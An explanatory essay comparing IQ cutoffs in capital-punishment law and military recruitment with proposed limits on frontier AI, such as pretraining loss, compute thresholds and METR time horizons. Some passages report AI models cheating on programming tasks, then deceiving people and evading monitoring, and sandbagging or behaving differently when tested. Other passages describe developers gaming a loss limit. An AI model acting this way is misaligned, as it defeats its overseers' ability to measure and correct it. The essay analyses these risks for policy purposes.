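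Florida courts once rejected a prisoner's claim of intellectual disability, without considering other evidence, unless the prisoner had at least one IQ score of 70 or below. Freddie Lee Hall lost because his seven valid scores were between 71 and 80. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the Supreme Court found two faults in this approach. Florida treated the score as final proof of a person's ability, although psychologists would also consider how the person copes with daily life, and it ignored the test's measurement error.

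After Hall's case, a state may still require an IQ of 70 or below, but its courts have to put an error range around each score. If the range reaches 70, they can't reject the claim on that score alone. The justices didn't specify how wide the range must be. With a standard error of 3 points, a range of one standard error either way protects prisoners who score up to 73, and a range of two protects those up to 76.

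The cutoff has therefore become a band of scores within which a court has to look at more evidence. A law on AI could use a similar band. Under a limit of 130, for instance, a regulator could clear models that score below 124 and investigate further when a model scores between 124 and 136.

### Five scores for one man

Joseph Smith murdered a man in Alabama in 1997. His school records include IQ scores of 75 and 74, and he scored 72 on a test for his sentencing in 1998. Years later he scored 78 on a test given by his lawyers' expert and 74 on one given by the state's expert. All five scores are above 70. But the range for the 72 starts at 69, using one standard error, and the 95 percent range for the 74 from the state's expert starts at 70.

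A federal trial court called this a close case and considered evidence about Smith's life, including his difficulty keeping a bank account and buying groceries. At the time of the crime, he did math at a kindergarten level and read at a fourth-grade level, according to PBS's *Supreme Court dismisses Alabama's bid to execute inmate with borderline intellectual disability*. Later tests put his reading at an eleventh-grade level, which the state's expert considered totally inconsistent with intellectual disability. That expert also thought Smith's uneven subtest scores looked more like a learning disability. In 2021 the court found that Smith was intellectually disabled and acknowledged that the result depended largely on which expert it believed.

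The Supreme Court agreed to decide how courts should weigh several scores and heard argument in December 2025, but it dismissed the case on May 21, 2026, without deciding the question. Smith's earlier win stands, so Alabama can't execute him. Whether and how states may consider several scores remains unresolved, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause’s Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled*.

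A month later, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case of Victor Saldaño, a Texas prisoner with four IQ scores. Totenberg (2026) reports in *Supreme Court declines to hear Texas man's intellectual disability case* that he is likely to be executed even though experts for both sides found him ineligible for the death penalty.

Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the four dissenters in Smith's case, recommended handling multiple scores by calculating a composite score, taking the median, or letting an expert judge where the scores cluster. Alabama also suggested using the average or the highest score. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that no legislature or appeals court appeared to have required any of these methods, and that none of the experts in the case had used one.

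A composite is less simple than it sounds. For n tests that each correlate with the others at r, it is

composite = 100 + (sum of the scores' distances from 100) / √(n + n(n − 1)r)

Smith's scores are 25, 26, 28, 22 and 26 points below 100, so their deviations from 100 sum to −127. Scores on the current Wechsler tests for children and adults correlate at 0.87 when the same teenagers take both. Smith took his tests over 35 years, so the correlation between his scores could well be lower.

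| Method | Smith's IQ |
|---|---|
| Highest score | 78 |
| Average | 74.6 |
| Median | 74 |
| Composite, if the tests correlate at 0.87 | 73.2 |
| Lowest score | 72 |
| Composite, if the tests correlate at 0.6 | 69.2 |

The composite is lower than the average because fewer people score this low across five tests than on one. If the correlation between the tests is below about 0.65, Smith's composite is below 70 even though none of his individual scores is.

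The error range is just as open to argument. Alito would let courts reject a claim if the whole range around the composite is above 70. With a correlation of 0.87 and an error of 3 points on each test, Smith's 95 percent range starts at 70.4, so he would lose. If differences between test results also count as error, the range starts at about 68, and he would get a fuller hearing.

### Outdated norms

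Alito's best argument is that five scores above 70 are much stronger evidence than one. If each test has an independent error of 3 points, the average of five has an error of 1.3 points, and Smith's average is more than three times that distance above 70. But the errors may not be independent. The Supreme Court pointed out in Hall's case that a test that is flawed, or consistently given in a flawed way, can repeatedly produce similar wrong scores.

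Old norms cause this kind of shared error. Because of the Flynn effect, the rise in raw performance from one generation to the next, someone who takes a test long after its norming is compared with a weaker group and gets too high an IQ. The usual correction is

corrected IQ = IQ − annual rise × years since norming

A score of 74 on norms set 15 years earlier becomes 69.5, below Alabama's cutoff, when adjusted using the traditional estimate that scores rise 0.3 points a year. It becomes 72.2 using the slower rise of 0.12 points a year that Winter and colleagues found between the last two adult Wechsler editions.

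Courts have disagreed about whether to make the correction. Kentucky's highest court refused in *Bowling v. Commonwealth* (2005), reasoning that the legislature had written 70 into the statute and could have allowed for aging norms. That same year, a federal appeals court told a trial judge in *Walker v. True* to consider the evidence for the effect. In 2014, the highest criminal court in Texas allowed experts to discuss the effect but not to subtract points for it. Whether a prisoner has a valid claim could therefore depend on the state, even with the same answers on the same test.

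A statute could easily address outdated test norms by specifying a correction or a maximum age for them. Testing an AI model repeatedly would not solve the problem, because every run would use the same norms.

### Scoring low on purpose

A prisoner who can avoid execution by scoring low on an IQ test has a reason to score low. Bobby Moore, a Texas prisoner, scored 74, with an error range of 69 to 79. A Texas court decided that his true IQ was in the upper part of that range because he had a motive to score low and may have been depressed. In *Moore v. Texas* (2017), the Supreme Court rejected this reasoning and held that courts can't use other possible sources of error to narrow the test's own error range.

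Suspicion alone is therefore not enough, but psychologists can test for effort directly. In the Test of Memory Malingering, an examiner shows someone 50 simple drawings, then shows each one next to a new drawing and asks which is familiar. Someone who guesses every time will get about 25 right, and has a less than 2 percent chance of getting 17 or fewer. A person who gets only 10 right almost certainly recognized the drawings and chose the wrong ones.

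Most people who fake are more careful than that, so examiners also use a much higher cutoff that even people with memory problems usually pass. However, some people with real disabilities fail it. Examiners can also look for odd patterns, such as missing easy questions but answering hard ones correctly.

Older records are often better evidence because the person had no reason to do badly when tested. Smith scored 75 and 74 at school, years before the murder. The requirement that a disability appear before age 18 therefore makes faking harder, whatever its medical purpose. A new AI model has no school records, and its developer controls what it learns and may prefer a low score.

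Justice Alito also argued that a person's higher scores are usually more accurate, because tiredness, anxiety and faking all lower scores. Justice Sotomayor cited experts who disagree, and bad norms or coaching can raise a score. But Alito is right about effort, since people can deliberately miss questions they know how to answer but can't choose to solve problems that are beyond them.

A minimum score is easier to enforce than a maximum, because a person can stay under a maximum just by making mistakes on purpose, but cheating past a minimum requires finding the answers in advance or getting help. During the draft, many young men tried to fail the American military's entrance test, while later volunteers wanted to pass.

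### The military's norming error

The Armed Forces Qualification Test gives recruits a percentile rank, which for decades compared them with the 11.7 million men in uniform at the end of 1944. The United States Code's *Limitation on enlistment and induction of persons* (2024) caps recruits from the 10th to the 30th percentile at 4 percent of those who join a service in a year. The Secretary of Defense can raise this cap to 20 percent at a service's request (Counsel Stack, *Limitation on enlistment and induction of persons*). The United States Code (2011) set the cap at 20 percent. It also set a minimum score for people without a high school diploma, barring those who scored below the 31st percentile.

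Congress first passed the quota in September 1980, just after the Pentagon discovered that its test scores had been wrong for more than four years.

The trouble began when the services agreed to share one test, the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery, from which they would calculate the percentile. *History of the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery* (Fischl, Hoshaw and colleagues, 1980) describes how the project fell behind schedule and analysts worked out the norms under severe time pressure. They tested about 1,500 people on each version but based the tables on 460 to 610 of them. Earlier tests had been linked to the wartime population through a common reference test, but the analysts linked this one to scores from the services' own more recent tests. The services began using the new test on January 1, 1976.

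By April, the committee in charge had noticed that too many recruits were getting top scores. It considered whether the questions had leaked or the norms were wrong. A study of 3,300 Marine recruits who had also taken an older test found that the new norms were too generous at every level. But the number of low-scoring recruits had hardly changed, which seemed to show that the norms for low scores were right. The committee made high scores harder to get and left most of the norms for low scores unchanged. One of its members, William Sims, later called the new table a negotiated position between conflicting analyses and almost certainly incorrect.

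According to CNA's *Solving a Marine Corps Recruiting Mystery*, test results indicated that the latest Marine recruits were the brightest ever, but General Robert Barrow told Sims, a CNA analyst, that drill instructors found them "just slow, really slow". CNA is a research organization that works for the Navy and Marine Corps. In 1979 Sims had recruits take both the new test and an old one that the services had used from 1960 to 1973. Half took the new test first and half took it second, so that practice wouldn't favor either test. He found that the new test's norms greatly overstated the ability of weaker recruits.

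The committee thought the error was too large to accept without another study. Army researchers gave the same older test to thousands of applicants and also found that low scores were inflated, though by less. The Pentagon corrected the norms in October 1980. CNA reports that by then, weak recruits had been receiving percentile ranks 15 to 17 points too high, and the services had taken in about 360,000 people whose correct scores would have made them ineligible.

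Someone at the 15th percentile could therefore appear to be at the 31st. On an IQ scale, that is about 8 points, well over twice the usual standard error. Retesting a recruit would not have revealed the error, because the second score would have come from the same faulty table. Under a quota, occasional mistakes in individual scores partly cancel out in the total, but an error that moves every score in the same direction does not.

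The two explanations for the high scores were compatible. Besides the norming error, Sims found that some recruiters were coaching applicants, and he developed a way to identify them. The coaching had made the norming error harder to see, because anyone who doubted the statistics could blame cheating.

The services also had an interest in the result, since stricter norms would have left them with fewer recruits. Fischl and colleagues mention a 1976 memorandum listing scores that would "probably be acceptable" to Army policymakers. An Army official denied that the supply of recruits had influenced the decision, and the committee did not adopt that list. Even so, the people who approved the norms worked for the organizations that needed the recruits. That incentive still exists, and 19FortyFive reports that the Pentagon's Inspector General found the Army and Navy had exceeded the legal quota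 for low-scoring recruits.

### Too high a score for the police

Courts have also considered a maximum score, which is closer to what an AI limit would need. In March 1996, Robert Jordan and 500 other people took a screening test for police jobs in southeastern Connecticut. It included the Wonderlic, a short test of cognitive ability. Jordan scored 33, and the city of New London refused to interview him because it considered only applicants who scored from 20 to 27.

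ABC News' *Court OKs Barring High IQs for Cops* equates a score of 33 with an IQ of 125, and the average police officer's score of 21 or 22 with an IQ of 104. If IQ rises evenly between those scores, the city's maximum score corresponded to an IQ of about 114, which roughly one adult in six exceeds.

The city argued that very able officers would get bored and leave soon after their expensive training. It relied on the test publisher's manual, which warned employers that hiring the highest scorer "can be self-defeating". Jordan sued, claiming that the policy violated his right to equal protection, and presented some evidence that high scorers are no less satisfied with their jobs.

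Jordan lost in the Second Circuit (*Jordan v. City of New London*, 2000). The judges applied the most lenient constitutional test, which requires only a conceivable rational basis for a policy, because there is no fundamental right to be a police officer and high scorers are not a group that the Constitution specially protects. The city didn't have to prove that clever officers quit more often. It only had to believe so and have some reason to, even if the policy was unwise. The order has no force as precedent, but the standard it applied is well established.

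Courts usually judge business regulation by the same lenient standard, so if Congress capped AI models' IQ scores at 130, it probably wouldn't need to prove that models above the limit are more dangerous than others. A developer would have a better chance of overturning the limit if it could persuade a court that the limit restricted free speech, because the government would then need a much stronger justification.

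A limit that survives a lawsuit may still be ineffective. Any applicant who knew about New London's maximum and could score 33 could also have scored 27 by leaving six of those answers blank. Few applicants would have known about the maximum, and hiring a bright one would have done the city little harm. With a ban on dangerous AI, developers would know the limit, and a single mistake could be serious.

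### What an AI limit could borrow

The military could repair its norms because it had an older test it trusted and could give both tests to thousands of similar people. Nobody could correct an AI model's IQ this way, because there is no trusted older measure of a model's intelligence and researchers haven't shown that any human-normed test measures the same ability in models as in people. If a norm table overstated every model's ability by 8 points, a regulator would have no obvious way to find out.

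AI tests are only partly secure, because testers usually have to send even private questions to a developer's computers. The military had a similar problem with recruiters, so it prepared additional versions of its test. An AI regulator could do the same if it could show that the versions were equally hard.

Independent examiners such as METR and Epoch AI already test models, although neither has a regulator's legal powers. In Smith's case, each side hired its own expert and the court chose between them. That can work for AI too, but it is a poor substitute for an examiner whom both sides accept. The drill instructors offered another kind of check, because they saw the recruits at work and had no part in the norming. Epoch AI's trials of models on real office tasks could serve the same purpose.

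A case-by-case hearing would be the easiest safeguard to provide. None exists yet for AI models, but Congress could create one. Few models would need it, since the number of leading models each year is small. The number of comparable human cases is also small, as Smith's lawyers found only 43 since 2014 in which courts had to weigh several IQ scores. A hearing for an AI model could cover the test's error, the testing conditions and what the model does in practice.

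Congress would have to decide who bears the burden of proof. In Alabama, prisoners facing execution must show that they more likely than not have a disability. A government prosecuting an AI developer would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the model was over the limit. Suppose the limit is 130, the standard error is 3 points and nothing else is known about the model. If the model scores 131, there is a 63 percent chance that its long-run average is above 130. That would meet Alabama's standard but fall far short of what a criminal conviction requires. Even 95 percent certainty would require a score of about 135.

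Hearings are also slow. Smith's federal case began in 2005, the trial court ruled in his favor in 2021, and the Supreme Court dismissed Alabama's appeal in 2026. The question still mattered after that delay because he remained in prison and his childhood scores were still valid evidence. A leading AI model, however, is usually obsolete within a year, so a regulator would have to decide at the start whether people could keep using it while the case was pending.

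## OpenAI's proposed limits and other measures not based on human norms

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies limit their models using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text and doesn't come from a test for people. Eight days later, OpenAI's two top executives compared this score to an IQ. Anthropic replied within the week that a limit on loss alone could make AI more dangerous.

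### How to calculate loss

AI companies train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge amount of text. In the second stage, much of which is reinforcement learning, the company rewards the model for good answers. This turns the text predictor into an assistant that can write programs and solve problems. Pretraining loss measures the model before the second stage.

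Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester shows the model the first three words and looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". After doing this for every token, the tester takes the natural logarithm of each probability and averages:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

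Suppose the model gave "really" a probability of 0.5, "like" 0.25 and "chocolate" 0.8. The three losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average is 0.77. The perplexity is then about 2.15, which means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on AI stated in perplexity would forbid models that score below the limit.

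### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers' many techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. If so, loss tracks the main source of progress. Loss also remains informative for longer than an exam score, because a model can keep getting better at prediction long after it has answered every exam question correctly.

To support the proposal, he published OpenAI's own figures, which the company measured on some of its internal code that it had kept out of training. 日本時事新聞's *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案 指標「パープレキシティ」の社内値を公開* (2026) lists all 14 values. These are nine of them, with the perplexities worked out from the losses:

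| Date | Model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 0.986 | 2.68 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.913 | 2.49 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 0.888 | 2.43 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.848 | 2.33 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.828 | 2.29 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.783 | 2.19 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| November 2026 | Unreleased model | 0.732 | 2.08 |

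Loss barely fell between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, put the rate of decline at about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Pachocki attributes most of the speed-up to long-running research and investment in computing, and only part to AI doing the research. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve could be an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it held out only a small amount of code.

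Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, although he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such a model, and how to attack the arguments for its safety, before anyone uses it. He also proposes common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", that no developer would cross until people can understand and monitor AI well enough. One milestone could be a replacement for today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

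Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, points out that Pachocki's proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be or when it should start. If the limit were 0.70, the industry would have little time to prepare, because OpenAI's unreleased model is already 0.032 above that, an increase that takes two and a half months at the recent rate.

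### "Closest approximation of model IQ"

On November 30, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, extended the idea in an essay. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence can be relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. A company would have to show it had enough safeguards before exceeding each limit. Altman and Brockman support using perplexity as the measure and call it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ".

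The proposal emphasizes shared rules because a cautious company can otherwise fall behind. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, which the proposal says hurt the company's competitive position. But the proposal doesn't specify a first limit, an inspector or a penalty, and it leaves society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence.

This is a different kind of limit from Pachocki's. He would stop at a certain loss until monitoring improves, and applying that rule doesn't require knowing how well people predict text. Altman and Brockman want to limit a gap between AI and people, which requires measuring both.

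### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but he sees three drawbacks to basing limits on loss.

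His main objection is that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Anthropic has an internal index of general capability, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) sets out its scores for four OpenAI models beside their losses:

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. If companies had agreed in 2024 to keep loss at or above 0.89, the agreement would have ruled out GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern, with nearly equal losses and scores of 130, 133 and 140.

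Anthropic's index might favor what reinforcement learning teaches, but an outside measure also fits Kaplan's account. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration in Epoch's capability index to April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat that year, so a regulator who watched only loss would have missed the acceleration.

Pachocki had anticipated the objection that loss doesn't reflect advances outside pretraining. It is one of four difficulties he named, according to Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. His phrase "and other measurements" would allow a second measure that does reflect those advances. Larsen and his co-authors, who write for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, want a limit on loss even without one, because they think it would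 slow companies down and that an incomplete standard can be improved. They also concede that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit.

According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), Kaplan worries that if companies can't improve pretraining, they will do more reinforcement learning instead, which "may be a more dangerous path". A model that learns by earning rewards can learn to earn them dishonestly. 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, describes an Anthropic experiment from 2025 in which models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to deceive people and evade monitoring.

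The remaining drawback is that a company can change its model's loss without changing much else about the model. Suppose a developer makes a model always give 10 percent of its probability to a meaningless token. Every other probability shrinks to 90 percent of what it was, so the loss rises by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss would go from 0.761 to 0.866, roughly where OpenAI's models were in early 2026. Setting the program to ignore that token would restore the original model.

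An auditor would easily catch this trick. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to read training code and data, and perhaps to train a model further to recover abilities its developer has hidden. They are less sure about changes made for an honest purpose. A company might train its models to predict several tokens at once or to fill in blanks, and the models' loss on ordinary next-token prediction could get worse for reasons unrelated to the limit.

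Kaplan would combine several measures, including a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, agrees that the last two deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance scores. Pachocki still supports limits. "We must establish a stopping point," he told *MIT Technology Review* in an interview published on December 7.

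### Every company has its own scale

Nobody can rank OpenAI's models against Anthropic's by comparing their published losses. One reason is that companies cut text into tokens differently. Take a file of 1,000 characters for which two models have the same total loss, 240. If company A's software cuts the file into 300 tokens and company B's cuts it into 400, then

loss of A = 240 / 300 = 0.80

loss of B = 240 / 400 = 0.60

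The models predict the file equally well, but a limit of 0.70 would ban only B's. In practice, Anthropic is in B's position. The LessWrong user Davidmanheim explains that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so each token is easier to predict and the loss looks lower (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026).

Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens corrects the problem, giving both models 0.24. Several OpenAI employees quickly replied to Davidmanheim that adjusting for tokens isn't hard, and he accepts that the proposal allows for it.

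The choice of text is a harder problem. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code. Repetitive code is easier to predict, so a company with more of it will have a lower loss even with the same model. Kaplan therefore thinks outsiders can compare only the slopes of the two curves. Larsen and colleagues believe a neutral organization could fairly easily assemble one set of text for everyone. It would have to keep the text secret and replace it after a leak, as with private benchmark questions.

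A shared text would still leave one of Pachocki's four difficulties, which is that nobody knows how low a model's loss can go. Some of what people write is unpredictable in principle, such as a randomly generated password in a piece of code, so no model can get its loss down to zero. A drop from 0.70 to 0.68 might be followed by dozens more or be close to the last one possible.

### What "relative to people" could mean

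Unlike IQ, loss has no norm group. This makes it better in one way for limiting very capable AI, because the formula defines a loss of 0.70 exactly, whether or not any person could reach it, whereas IQ scores above about 160 lack supporting evidence.

People can take the test, though. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, had people guess English text letter by letter in 1951. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues compared people with modern models. In one experiment, people guessed the next token in passages from the web. In the other, people judged which of two tokens was more likely to come next, and the researchers used these judgments to estimate their perplexity, because nobody can state a probability for each of tens of thousands of tokens. People did worse in both experiments than GPT-3 Ada, the smallest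 version of GPT-3 that OpenAI sold.

The people tested had little practice at predicting text and might improve with training. But GPT-3 Ada could barely write a coherent paragraph. Models became better than people at predicting text years before they could do most jobs even badly, so matching human performance on this scale falls far short of what people mean by human-level AI.

Giving loss a norm group would make the problem obvious. Suppose OpenAI's programmers took the company's test and had an average loss of 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. (These numbers are invented, since no one has published such a trial.) Turning the sign around, because a lower loss is better, the deviation IQ formula gives

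GPT-3.5: 100 + 15 × (1.5 − 0.986) / 0.1 ≈ 177

GPT-6.2 Astra: 100 + 15 × (1.5 − 0.761) / 0.1 ≈ 211

Under the first of these, a 2022 chatbot that often failed at arithmetic would score as a genius, and a limit of "no more than 50 points above people" would have banned it.

Altman and Brockman probably mean something else, perhaps that particular losses correspond to particular abilities, which we can compare with people's. OpenAI's chart labels GPT-3.5 with fluent conversation and GPT-5.6 Sol with expert cybersecurity, and Pachocki reports that models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. A limit could then be the loss at which models start to outdo the best human experts in some field.

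But OpenAI could add the labels only afterward. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development whom Mowshowitz quotes, observes that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The labels can also change. A loss of 0.904 corresponded to GPT-4o's abilities in May 2024 and to o1's much greater abilities later that year. If the comparison with people comes from the labels, it depends on the tests behind them, which have all the problems of exams and benchmarks.

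"Relative to people" is better read as relative to people's ability to supervise AI. Altman and Brockman say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Loss is somewhat related to this, because OpenAI's researchers reported on November 10 that as loss falls, models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors with less to read. They also cautioned that loss is an imperfect guide to how easy a model is to monitor. On this reading, the relevant gap is between what a model can do unseen and what its supervisors can detect. A company could measure that gap directly by having a model attempt forbidden actions in a test and counting how many the monitors miss. The result would depend on both people and AI, but it would not be an IQ, and it would change whenever the monitors improved.

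### Limits on computing power

Lawmakers already use a measure that has even less to do with people. A compute threshold is a legal trigger set by the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Three examples differ in where they put the line and in what happens above it:

| Rule | Operations | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty (2025) | 10^24 | Ban on training |
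| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | The law presumes systemic risk; developer must assess and reduce it |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) | 10^26 | Developer must publish safety information and report serious incidents |

Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 training operations and Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5 × 10^26. GPT-4 would be illegal under the treaty and subject to the European duties but not the Californian ones. Grok 4 exceeds all three thresholds. Recent figures are scarce because most companies don't publish them. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training operations, which would show how much of the fall in losses came from bigger computers and how much from better methods.

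The great advantage of counting operations is that a developer can do it before training ends, or even before it starts. If a company has 10,000 chips that each carry out 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, it reaches 10^25 after

10^25 / (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days

Nobody can calculate in advance on which day a model will reach an IQ of 130.

The number of training operations doesn't measure what a model can do. As developers find better methods, they need fewer operations to reach the same ability. If the number needed fell to a third each year, a model that takes 10^25 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^24 in two years and fall below the treaty's limit in the third. Caputo (2025) pointed out early on, in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, that laws on frontier AI were based on the assumption that larger pretraining runs were the route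 to more capable AI, while companies were turning to models that reason for longer when they answer. OpenAI's figures have since cast doubt on the idea that gains from pretraining were running out, but the operations a model uses while answering still don't count toward a training threshold.

The European law partly addresses this problem. Its threshold creates only a presumption, so a developer can argue that its model lacks the capabilities the law targets, and regulators can designate a smaller model that has them. The proposed treaty would lower its limit over time and restrict research into more efficient training. That would close the gap, but it would also mean policing what scientists may study.

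A limit on loss has the same gap in a milder form. Better methods lower a model's loss, so a limit on loss accounts for them. The commentator Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, prefers it to a limit on computing power for that reason. But a company held at a loss of 0.70 could keep discovering better methods without using them, which Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. If the company later broke the agreement, or a rival stole its methods, either could very quickly make the progress that the limit had prevented. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman rejects all limits on finished models and would instead cap the computing power companies may use.

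Such a cap has to distinguish research that makes AI more capable from safety work and from serving customers. Westover and Sheffield (2026) attempt a definition in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* They note that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, which would be impossible to evade but would also restrict the safety research that a slowdown is meant to allow. Their own definition errs toward counting too much. It doesn't require testing models against human norms or any other standard, so it can't be used to tell whether anyone is close to superintelligence.

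### Hours of human work

Of all the proposed measures, METR's time horizon has the clearest link to people. Its researchers introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They first timed human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software. They then gave the tasks to AI models and fitted a curve to the results. In a simple form, the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

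Here t is the time an expert takes to complete a task, and b is how sharply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026).

The five hours are how long the tasks take people, not how long the model took or could work unsupervised. A model that finishes a five-hour task in two minutes gets the same credit as one that needs a day. The figure also depends on the chosen success rate, which here is 50%. At an 80% success rate, METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 was only 27 minutes, so a legal limit of one hour would have banned the model if it used the 50% rate and allowed it if it used the 80% rate.

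The time horizon resembles an age equivalent, but it is measured in hours instead of years. It avoids the worst defect of age equivalents, which is that average test scores stop rising in early adulthood. Human tasks have no comparable maximum length, and some projects take decades. A legislature could in principle set a limit at a week, a month or a year of expert work, and voters would roughly understand what it meant.

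The scale has become harder to use as models have improved. Horizons used to double about every seven months, or slightly more than triple each year. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that they now grow about tenfold a year. At that pace, a successor to Opus 4.5 released a year later would have a horizon of about 48 hours. To measure that, METR would have to time people on tasks at least that long. If it paid three experts to do each of 100 such tasks, this would take more than 14,000 hours of skilled work before METR could test any model.

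In April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) warned that METR's famous chart might soon be obsolete. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to speeding up AI research were getting harder to measure. Even for Opus 4.5, METR's 95 percent confidence interval ran from under two hours to over twenty, so a ten-hour limit would have fallen in the middle of it.

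Critics also doubt that the tasks resemble real work, which is the first objection in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. METR needs tasks with clear instructions and a result that software can check, but when Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own staff's work, the models did worse on those that required judgment. A defender can reply that METR never set out to measure all work. It is mainly interested in whether AI can speed up AI research, much of which is programming. Such a speedup is one of the most important things to detect when enforcing a ban on superintelligence. The AI Futures Project has called the benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

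For a limit, I would be wary of one more thing.

### Single dangerous abilities

A time horizon averages over many tasks, so it can hide one ability that is dangerous by itself. A model might fail at most week-long programming projects and still be able to help someone make a pathogen. AI companies therefore set separate thresholds for the abilities that worry them most. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, for example, has thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

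A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level in biology if it could give meaningful help to novices who want to create a known biological or chemical threat. For self-improvement, "High" means a model as useful to each OpenAI researcher as a capable mid-career research engineer. Both definitions refer to people, but neither ranks the model among them. The biology definition depends on what researchers call uplift, or how much more people can do with the model than without it.

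They can measure uplift with an experiment. Suppose 50 novices attempt a harmless laboratory task with ordinary internet access and 10 succeed, while 20 of another 50 succeed with the model's help. The uplift is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 50 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 50) ≈ 0.09

The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 38 points. A limit of 10 points would fall inside that interval, and narrowing the interval enough to tell whether a model exceeds the limit could take hundreds of volunteers for each new model.

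Companies have usually acted before they had such certainty. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it couldn't rule out that the model would help novices make such weapons. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology, also as a precaution. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's loss chart labels GPT-5.6 Sol as expert level by July 2026.

Thresholds of this kind are closely tied to the harm, as are the bills' definitions based on disempowering humanity. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favors a similar principle for slowing AI down. 日本時事新聞 reports that in a September essay, he preferred stages that depend on what developers observe a model can do and how safe it is.

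Limits tied to specific abilities can't catch an ability that nobody thought to list. Pachocki expects models at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 to have new abilities that "we may not be testing for" yet. He also expects models to get better at noticing when they are being tested, and a model that notices may behave differently. By contrast, general measures such as a falling loss or a rising operation count are signs that something has changed, even if they don't show what.

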